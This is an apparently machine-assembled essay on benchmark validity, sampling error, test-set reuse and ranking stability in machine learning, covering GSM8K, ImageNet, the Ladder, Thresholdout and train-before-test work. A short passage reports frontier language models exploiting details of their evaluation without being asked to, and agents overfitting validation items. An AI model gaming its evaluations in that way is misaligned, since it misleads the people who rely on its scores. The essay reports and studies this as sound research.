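# Construct validity and calibration in machine learning benchmarks

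## What a benchmark score is and how it can mislead

A machine learning benchmark is a task, a set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The result is usually a single number, such as 80% correct. People read this number as evidence of a broader ability, such as mathematics or coding, and hardly anyone cares about the particular items. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as a model's capabilities.

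In psychological testing, a construct is a property that a test's makers want to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or social bias. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of that property. Calibration is the related problem of determining how hard the test items are and how to compare models that answered different ones.

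### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems from the AI company OpenAI, is a simple example. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 problems from human writers and kept 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model must work out the total. She sold 24 in May, so the answer is 72. A model may write out its working, but its score depends only on the final answer, so 72 earns a point and anything else earns nothing. Researchers call this rule exact match. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% of them used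 exact match for at least part of the scoring.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem (what the model has to predict), a standard dataset with separate training and test portions, a scoring metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. Leaderboards can be informal. The computer scientist Yann LeCun kept one for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, on his personal website. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints a snapshot of it from February 1999, in which error rates range from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network.

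Small decisions about these parts affect the score. Exact match gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues report that some solutions do. They also estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain errors serious enough to break them. At that rate, a test of 1,000 problems could have up to 19 bad ones, which would hardly matter when models score 40% but would matter a good deal when they score 97%.

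GSM8K is now useful mainly for teaching. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the benchmark's training problems) would need a model of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80%, more than 50,000 times the size of the largest model they tried. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported more than 80% from small models that were trained on synthetic problems and used a verifier, a second model that chooses among candidate answers.

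### From empirical error to expected error

A score on GSM8K describes a model's answers to 1,000 particular problems. In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka, slightly simplified, the *empirical error* of a model *f* on *n* test items is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\ell$ is the scoring rule, which assigns an error to each response. Under exact match, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a model that gets 800 of 1,000 problems right has an empirical error of 0.2.

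The quantity of interest is usually the *expected error*, the model's average error over the whole population behind the test items:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

where $(X, Y)$ is a random draw of an item and its answer from that population. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has the whole population. For GSM8K the population is something like all the problems that the same writers might have produced under the same instructions, which is a good deal narrower than grade-school mathematics.

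*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the larger set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow an inference from empirical to expected error:

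1. The test data are independent of the model.
2. The items are independent draws from one and the same population.
3. There are enough items for the average to settle near its true value.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, breaks the independence between the model and the test data. Adaptive overfitting does so more slowly, as developers keep choosing whatever design scores well on the same test set. The requirement that test items be drawn independently is harder to check, because no direct test for it exists. In practice, it limits the estimate to the population that the items came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A model that depends somewhat on the test data may still have a usable score, although the guaranteed margin of error can become much wider.

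### Sampling error

Even when all three conditions hold, a different draw of 1,000 problems would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For items marked right or wrong, with a share *p* correct out of *n*, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

If a model scores 80% on 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 percentage points, either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, the margin for a score of 80% would be about 6 points.

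The gaps between models on a leaderboard are often smaller than these. Suppose a second model scores 82% on the same 1,000 problems. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of 3.4 points on the difference, so the two-point lead could easily be luck. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item instead, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and much of the noise then cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the margin falls to about 2.4 points, which is still wider than the lead.

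The simple formula can also understate the standard error. It assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school problems, has 2,500 items but only 250 distinct problems. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, it tripled.

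Rerunning a model on the same questions reduces only some of the uncertainty in its score. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on a given question, and repeated answers reduce only the second part. In an example where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, but a third of it would remain however many answers were collected. Some published error bars reflect reruns alone, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) advises readers to treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

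### Reliability and validity

All of these calculations concern reliability, which is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement. A score can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* gives an invented example in which a coding benchmark produces almost the same ranking every time and passes every internal consistency check. Its items came from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are the ones whose training data included that site, so the scores reflect memory for particular solutions. Expanding the benchmark to 100,000 items from the same site would shrink the margin around a score of 80% to a quarter of a percentage point, but it would not better support the claim that these models can code.

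Something close to this happens with AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Bean and colleagues found such judges in 17.1% of benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges, reports that high consistency on retesting often masks severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always preferred the first answer would give the same verdicts whenever the test was repeated in the same order, but those verdicts would carry no information about quality. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal the bias.

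Cobbe and colleagues offered GSM8K as a probe of informal reasoning. They said its main difficulty lies in both interpreting the question properly and working through the steps, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the question. Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Their distinction seems right, because a score may support one interpretation and not another.

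### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" has two unrelated uses in this field. One, *test calibration*, means estimating the properties of test items, especially their difficulty, and placing items and models on a common scale. Without it, 80% on an easy test and 80% on a hard one look the same. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of a correct answer to the test taker's ability and the item's properties. NIST used a related statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from the answers of 22 language models. The chemistry questions were especially difficult. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates.

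*Confidence calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a model states and how often it is right. A model with good confidence calibration is correct on about 70 of every 100 answers to which it gives a 70% probability. Cobbe and colleagues use this sense when they describe a model as becoming "uncalibrated and overconfident" after many passes over the same training data. Confidence calibration and test calibration can each exist without the other. A weak model that gives every answer a 30% chance of being correct, and is right 30% of the time, has perfect confidence calibration, but this does not show how difficult the test is. Disputes over what benchmark scores mean are mostly about test calibration.

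### Two traditions

Hardt and Recht trace the first machine learning benchmark to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 writers. Highleyman mailed copies to other researchers on punch cards. One recipient, Woody Bledsoe, trained a system on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten.

The practice became an institution only in the 1980s, because DARPA, the US defence research agency, had paid for a good deal of AI work that delivered less than it promised. Charles Wayne, who managed a DARPA speech-recognition programme that began in 1986, proposed stricter evaluation as a remedy. The standards agency NIST prepared shared speech datasets, and Wayne judged the programme by performance on them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, contains recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, with separate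 training and test portions. This arrangement of public training data, unseen test data and an agreed score became known as the common task framework. Kenneth Church, in a tribute that Hardt and Recht quote, called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour. The hourly testing helped them improve quickly, but it also made it harder to keep the test data independent of the model.

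Researchers can score a speech recogniser by counting the words it gets wrong. Personality and general cognitive ability offer nothing so definite to count, so psychological and educational testers had to argue that their questions measured these traits at all, and they developed standards for such arguments. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to these tests, with models as the test takers and data points as the test items. The comparison was weaker when benchmarks consisted of digits and recorded sentences. Many benchmarks are now named after abilities such as "reasoning", so machine learning researchers also have to argue that their tests measure those abilities.

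Four views of benchmarks draw on these traditions in different proportions. The one closest to ordinary statistics treats a benchmark as a sample from a population of items, which researchers should renew when overuse has worn it out. Another treats it as a contest, whose rankings can be trustworthy even where the scores are not. People who start from psychological testing regard it as a measure of a construct, and want evidence for that reading before anyone relies on it. Others emphasise the scale, and hold that scores from different tests become comparable only after someone has calibrated the items. The disagreement comes down to four questions:

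1. When models score lower on a newly collected test set, is the cause overfitting to the old set, contamination, or a difference between the two sets of items?
2. Do benchmarks measure the constructs in their names?
3. Are estimates of item difficulty stable enough across models and over time to support a common scale?
4. Do benchmark scores predict how well models perform in actual use?

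## The view that a test set is a sample to be renewed

People who see a benchmark as a sample use its items to estimate how well a model would do on unseen items, much as a pollster uses 1,000 voters to estimate the views of an electorate. A pollster who questioned the same 1,000 people for ten years, and showed the parties the results every week, would end up measuring how well the parties had learned to please those 1,000. The remedy is to question new people or, for a benchmark, to collect new items.

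The view is attractive because it assumes little. The statistics hold for any model, however its developers built it, and researchers can measure the error on the next batch of problems without first defining reasoning. Developers may reuse a test set until their models fit its quirks, items may leak into training data, or the population may change, as programming libraries do from year to year. A fresh sample from the current population addresses all three problems.

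Leakage is the easiest to demonstrate. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes deliberately overfitting BART, a small language model from 2019, to public test sets. One version scored 92% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, while the best model on the leaderboard used for comparison scored 80.9%. On LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, it scored 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the leaderboard's best model.

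### How much reuse can cost

Adaptive overfitting is subtler, because a developer can do it without ever seeing an answer. Suppose first that somebody fixes *k* models in advance and scores them all on the same *n* items. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of *n* independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. Adding up the risk over *k* models gives

$$\Pr\left(\max_{i \le k} |\hat{R}(f_i) - R(f_i)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

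If the right-hand side is set to 5%, the margin is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With *n* = 10,000, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It grows as the square root of log(*k*)/*n*, so slowly that evaluating a fixed list of models could hardly make a test set unreliable.

The bound no longer applies when later models depend on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only scores. On a test with two possible answers per item, the attacker submits *k* sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer on each item. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the attacker keeps about 500 sets, whose average accuracy is 50.4% by chance. On a typical item, about 252 of the 500 answers are correct, give or take 11, so the majority is right about 57%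 of the time, compared with half the time on new items.

| Models scored (*k*), with *n* = 10,000 | Margin if fixed in advance | √(*k*/*n*) | Gain from the voting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 0.10 | about 2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 0.32 | about 7 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 1.00 | about 21 points |

The attack's gain grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*), with a constant factor of a little over a fifth. Hardt and Recht show that no strategy can do much more damage. A score on *n* items can take only *n* + 1 values, so at most (*n* + 1)<sup>*k*</sup> different models can arise in *k* rounds. Applying the fixed-in-advance bound to all of them gives an error of order √(*k* log(*n* + 1)/*n*).

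Choosing a model's attributes and testing it on the same holdout set (data reserved for testing) can inflate its measured accuracy. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a version of this routine that many analysts would recognise, using data with 10,000 random attributes and labels unrelated to them. Their analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both the training set and a holdout set of 10,000 items, combined 500 of them into a simple classifier, and checked it on the same holdout set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, while the true accuracy was 50%.

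### Releasing less information

Since the damage comes through the scores, a test's owner can limit it by revealing less. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout set only through the following procedure:

1. The analyst submits something to check, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
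2. The algorithm computes it on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.01, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
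5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for releasing statistics about a dataset while hiding the influence of any one record. If no reply depends much on any one item, the analyst cannot tailor a model to particular items. The number of checks the procedure can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of checks that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst could still use Thresholdout to find a good classifier.

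Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a competition, where people mostly want to know who is ahead:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point.
2. A participant submits a model, and the organiser computes its error.
3. If the error beats the best so far by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old best again.

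If the best error so far is 20%, a model with 19.6% changes nothing, while a model with 18.7% changes the displayed score to 19%. Error cannot fall below zero, so with one-point steps the score can change only about 100 times however many models people submit, and an attacker can learn little about the test set from it. Blum and Hardt prove that, for *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error in the displayed best score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. For *n* = 10,000 and ignoring constants, this is 0.12 for a thousand submissions and 0.13 for a million. With a test set of this size, the guarantee is too loose to separate close competitors, but it weakens little as submissions increase.

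A version of the Ladder without a fixed step requires each new model to beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between them. Blum and Hardt ran it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition, and the rankings were very close to Kaggle's own. This shows that the method does little harm to an honest competition. It is weaker evidence that the method prevents overfitting, because that competition had seen little of it. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later presented a new attack on the Ladder and an algorithm that withstands it better.

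### Why scores differ between an old and a new test set

Both methods stretch the life of an old sample. Collecting a new one raises a different problem, which is how to read the result. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's old and new error into three terms. With $\hat{R}$ for error on a test set and $R$ for expected error on the population behind it,

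$$\hat{R}_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The adaptivity term is how much the old test set overstates the model's performance, beyond ordinary luck in the draw of the old items. The distribution term is the difference between the two populations, such as the new items being harder. The sampling term is the luck of the new draw. It is the only term that standard formulas can bound, because nobody could have fitted a model to items that did not yet exist.

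Say a model has an error of 10% on the old set and 18% on a new set of 10,000 items. Sampling error will rarely account for more than one of the eight points. The other seven could come from overfitting, harder items or both, and one model's two scores can't show which. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models of different ages. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old set, so they should lose more accuracy on the new one if overfitting caused the drop. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used image benchmarks, later and better models generally lost less.

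For language models, leakage also adds to the first term. A model that has memorised old test items has a lower error on them than its expected error, and the formula does not separate this effect from the effect of years of tuning.

### Why reuse has done less harm than theory allows

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for keeping them locked away. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) nonetheless found little evidence of serious overfitting when they compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

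One explanation is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pairs of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on an image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were independent. When two models nearly always succeed and fail together, an unlucky sample of images distorts both scores in the same way, so testing the second model adds little risk. By the ordinary calculation, about 257,000 models can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images before the chance that at least one score is off by more than a percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for pairwise similarity raises that number about fourfold. Assuming also that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent raises it to about 100 million.

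These figures are for models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove that similarity can help in the adaptive case, but the size of the benefit depends on every model an analyst might have tried, which makes it much harder to measure. They found that models from an automated search on CIFAR-10, which chose each design in light of earlier ones, agreed with each other 97.5% of the time.

Researchers may also follow the Ladder without meaning to. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses a test set only to check for a clear improvement on the previous best is in effect running their algorithm. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea on AI agents that do machine learning research. They gave an agent one bit of feedback per attempt, which told it only whether the new model beat its best so far. On all eight of their datasets,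 this agent did as well as or slightly better than one that saw full scores.

The same experiments support a related explanation, that good designs can be described briefly. Bertran and colleagues had an agent search for good models, compressed its strategy into 32 tokens (word fragments), and gave this note and the training data to a fresh agent. A note that short can specify the architecture and optimiser but not the peculiarities of thousands of validation items. The fresh agent matched the original to within 5% at 38 of 41 points in the searches. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, and a fresh agent could not reproduce the advantage at any of them, even from a longer note.

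I expect these explanations to hold best where developers optimize a single score, which language-model developers rarely do. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers leaderboards that report many criteria and let users weight them as they like. Many more submissions can then rank first under some weighting, and each new record reveals a little more about the test items. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of that logarithm, about 14 for a million submissions, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Allouah and Duchi note that this is a worst case and that nobody knows how often ordinary development comes near it.

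But some people do deliberately tune models on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes choosing a model's settings this way as common practice, and cites a single model that reached the top ranks of the ADMET leaderboards, which cover drug properties, after such tuning. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), frontier language models searching for better programs exploited details of their evaluation even though nobody had framed the task as an attack. The reassuring evidence about reuse comes mostly from people and agents who were not trying to exploit the test.

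### Renewing tests for language models

With image benchmarks, researchers usually knew what a model had trained on. Developers now train language models on vast web crawls, and the Max Planck Institute essay points out that evaluators neither know nor control what those crawls contain. Efforts to renew test sets in 2025 and 2026 have therefore had to address leakage as much as reuse, and they take four main forms.

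**Private test sets.** The organiser keeps the items secret and publishes only scores. This protects against leakage as long as the items stay secret, but testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the questions there. It does not protect against reuse. Allouah and Duchi stress that developers who keep submitting models and reading the scores are still adapting to the same hidden items. Kaggle limits how often participants can submit and, to some extent, how precise the published scores are. After a competition ends, it ranks all submissions on a second hidden portion of the test set. Because outsiders cannot see the items, only the organiser can check them for wrong answers.

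Some evaluators use contest problems, exam papers or news that appeared after a model's training data ends. The model cannot have memorised an item that did not exist, and no developer can have tuned on it. Bertran and colleagues recommend such data as the most direct answer to the worry that their agents already knew the validation items. These tests also follow the population of items as it changes, so a fall in the score may mean only that this year's problems are harder. Each item stops being fresh once models are trained on later data. A problem from March is fresh for a model whose data ends in January but not for one whose data ends in June, so two models with different cutoffs may have few fresh items in common. A new problem can also be a reworked version of an old one that the model may have seen in training.

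**Items generated from templates.** A program changes the names and numbers in a problem and computes the new answer. In the GSM8K problem about the girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, any even number can replace 48, and the answer is one and a half times that number. New versions take almost no work to produce, so every evaluation can use a new set, and neither memorised answers nor tuning to particular numbers will help. But the variety is mostly superficial. A thousand versions of ten templates provide little more information about a model's mathematical ability than ten problems do, for the same reason that Miller's error bars widened when many questions shared a passage. A model that has learned the ten templates will pass every version. Templates also do not address a changing population.

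The organiser of a continuously refreshed benchmark replaces its questions on a schedule. LiveBench, a collection of language-model tasks, does this to limit contamination. Regular replacement also limits reuse, since what developers learn about one set of questions helps them less with the next. However, someone has to pay indefinitely for new questions to be written and checked. Scores from different editions are also not directly comparable, so the organiser must rerun older models or link the editions statistically.

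Between refreshes, a regularly renewed benchmark is as vulnerable to overfitting through reuse as any other. Allouah and Duchi attacked an October 2024 snapshot of LiveBench with 2,048 submissions. Each used a random rule to pass each question to one of two existing models, and a final rule combined the promising ones by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. When the leaderboard showed results by task, the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions from the same snapshot in 88.4% of trials. When it showed only new overall records, this happened in 76% of trials. The number of submissions since the last refresh may therefore matter more to organisers than the time elapsed.

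The attack is also good evidence for renewing test sets. Allouah and Duchi ran it 250 times on each of four benchmarks, and the final rule never came first on the held-out questions, so a modest number of unused questions was enough to detect every false winner.

### The same recipe, the same faults

A fresh sample drawn by the same method will have the same flaws. If a coding benchmark takes its problems from one tutorial site, as in the Stanford AIMS Lab's invented example, next year's problems from that site will be new but just as narrow. Hardt and Recht make the statistical version of this point, which is that the theory guarantees generalisation only to more data from the same source. This is the main objection to the sampling view, and I think it is decisive on the question of what a test measures, because renewal can show that a score accurately estimates something without showing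 what that something is.

The procedure for building a test set may not even be repeatable, because drawing a new sample from "the same population" can involve many small, unstated decisions. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of images. All the images were correctly labelled, and the sets differed only in how strongly human labellers had to agree that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy varied by 14 points among the three sets.

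Defenders of the view can reply that no other method tests independence so directly. Searching the training data for test items requires access that most developers do not give, and it can miss paraphrases. The worst-case bounds describe only what could have happened to a test set. New items are independent of every existing model by construction, whatever its developers did.

The reply is strongest when both samples come from one population, which is easiest to arrange when the benchmark is first built. Recht and colleagues describe the ideal, in which a benchmark's creators collect more items than they need, split them at random, and keep one part hidden for several years. The distribution term is then zero, and any gap beyond sampling error must come from reuse or leakage. They knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so they had to imitate the original collection a decade later.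 Holding back half of the items makes the margin of error on the published half about 40% wider, but that seems worth accepting in order to check later whether the scores are still valid.

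## The view that rankings matter more than scores

A researcher choosing between two designs needs to know which is better, and hard items or label errors that lower both scores may not change the answer. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, one of the inventors of the Ladder, bases his general view of benchmarks on this point. He writes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but rankings often do, so he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He makes this argument in a 2026 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and in an earlier essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director.

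In the 2010s, researchers often tested a design on CIFAR-10, whose tiny images fall into only ten classes, and scaled it up to ImageNet if it did well. Hardt admits that relying so heavily on so little data might look reckless. Yet popular models rank in largely the same order on both datasets, and the order also changed little when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable.

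### ImageNot

A rebuilt test set is still a close copy of the original. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead made a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but differs from it in most other ways. They wanted to know whether researchers competing on such a dataset would have made the same progress.

They took their images from LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images from the web, and their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree. They removed every noun that belonged to an ImageNet class, along with nouns that had too few images or suggested unsafe content. They then used RoBERTa, a text-only language model, to compare captions with each noun's dictionary definition, and assigned each class the images whose captions matched most closely, without human annotators checking the labels.

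ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot's classes are arbitrary and mostly unrelated. ImageNet's labels were 99.7% correct in a sample of 80 categories, and ImageNot's contain far more errors. The two datasets are not fully independent, because ImageNot's images come from LAION-5B, whose makers filtered it with CLIP, an image model whose developers knew ImageNet.

Salaudeen and Hardt then retrained six landmark families of image networks from scratch: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt. Someone who knows the expected ranking could keep adjusting a network until it ranked where expected, so they set rules beforehand. They could tune only the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They tried the same settings for every network, with the same number of runs, and could add settings only if a network failed to train at all.

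The networks ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, although their accuracies were much lower. The best network reached about 50%, compared with about 85% on ImageNet and 0.1% for random guessing. A straight line fitted the two sets of accuracies with an adjusted R² of 0.98 and a slope of 0.46, so a gain of ten percentage points on ImageNet went with a gain of about 4.6 on ImageNot. Each network's improvement relative to AlexNet was also roughly the same on both datasets.

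This is strong evidence about these networks, but there are few of them, and their order is easier to preserve because they span a decade of rapid progress. Salaudeen and Hardt chose them partly for their popularity. A network becomes popular partly by working well on other people's data, so a design that succeeded only on ImageNet would probably have been left out.

### Transfer beyond ImageNet

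*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) provided earlier evidence by applying 16 networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image datasets. When the researchers left each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new data was 0.99. When they trained the whole network further, it was 0.96. The first result depended heavily on how the networks had been trained on ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that the features networks learn from ImageNet are less general than people had thought, but that ImageNet architectures generalize well, and Hardt's view depends only on the second conclusion.

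Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt later found a limit to this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023). They found that all of those 12 datasets came from the web, often from keyword searches on Flickr or Google. They then tested 19 networks on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes, including camera-trap photographs of wild animals, eye scans and pictures of diseased cassava leaves. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, ten more points of ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of half a point or less on four of the six datasets, 1.1 points on the camera traps and 2.9 on images of human proteins.

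Fang and colleagues could show that there was still plenty of room to improve on the eye scans, so the flat line did not mean that the networks had reached the best possible performance. Their Inception-ResNet network scored 0.896 on the competition's scale, while the winning team scored 0.927 with the same architecture but different training methods and extra data. Newer architectures did not provide that improvement.

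They also cite a study by Tuggener and colleagues of 500 architectures, some of them tested on data from outside the web. When the networks were trained from scratch, as in the ImageNot experiment, ImageNet accuracy did not predict accuracy on the other datasets well. ImageNot has unusual classes and messy labels, but its pictures still come from the web. The case for stable rankings is therefore much stronger for web images than for images in general.

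### Why label errors can leave a ranking intact

ImageNot's ranking survived a large number of wrong labels, and simple arithmetic shows how it could. Suppose that classifier A is right on 90% of yes-or-no items and classifier B on 80%, and that somebody replaces 40% of the answer key with coin flips. Each classifier agrees with a coin flip half the time, so the expected scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74 \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

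Both scores drop sharply and the lead shrinks from ten points to six, but A stays ahead. Detecting a smaller lead takes more items, though noise of this kind cannot reverse the lead on average.

The argument depends on the errors not favouring the weaker classifier. Suppose the annotators tend to make the same mistakes as B. On a test of 1,000 items, they mislabel 60, all of them items that A gets right and B gets wrong. A's score falls from 900 to 840 and B's rises from 800 to 860. These errors reverse the order with only 6% of the key wrong, although the coin flips left it unchanged with 20% wrong. AI judges are an obvious source of such errors, since Hardt notes that they are biased in their own favour. He writes that even the best statistical correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels when the new models are at least as good as the judge.

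Benchmark designers usually collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, where the condition holds and the budget is large enough, it is better to collect one label per item and use more items if the only goal is to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers. Suppose A and B from the earlier example make independent mistakes, annotators are right 80% of the time, and the budget covers 300 labels. Three labels on each of 100 items raise the accuracy of the key to about 90%, but the worse classifier comes out ahead about 6% of the time. With one label on each of 300 items, this happens about 2% of the time.

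The theorem fails if label noise systematically favours the worse classifier, if majority voting happens to improve the labels where that helps the better one, or if the items themselves are expensive. The scores are also inaccurate, since a perfect classifier would score only 80% with one label per item from these annotators.

### Unequal preparation for the test

The networks in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same images, but developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include far more material that resembles the benchmarks than others do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They distinguish it from contamination because it doesn't require test items to leak, and they do not regard it as malpractice. But it can put a worse model ahead of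 a better one if the worse model has trained on more of this material.

Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it. This can change how much progress models appear to have made over time. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, newer and older models follow the same scaling law on MMLU after the adjustment. Most cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear only above a certain model size, also disappear.

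In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they fine-tuned the model for five passes over the benchmark's training data at three learning rates, kept the version that did best on separate validation items, and scored it on the test set. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

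| | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the rest | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation in scores explained by one factor | 70% | 86% |

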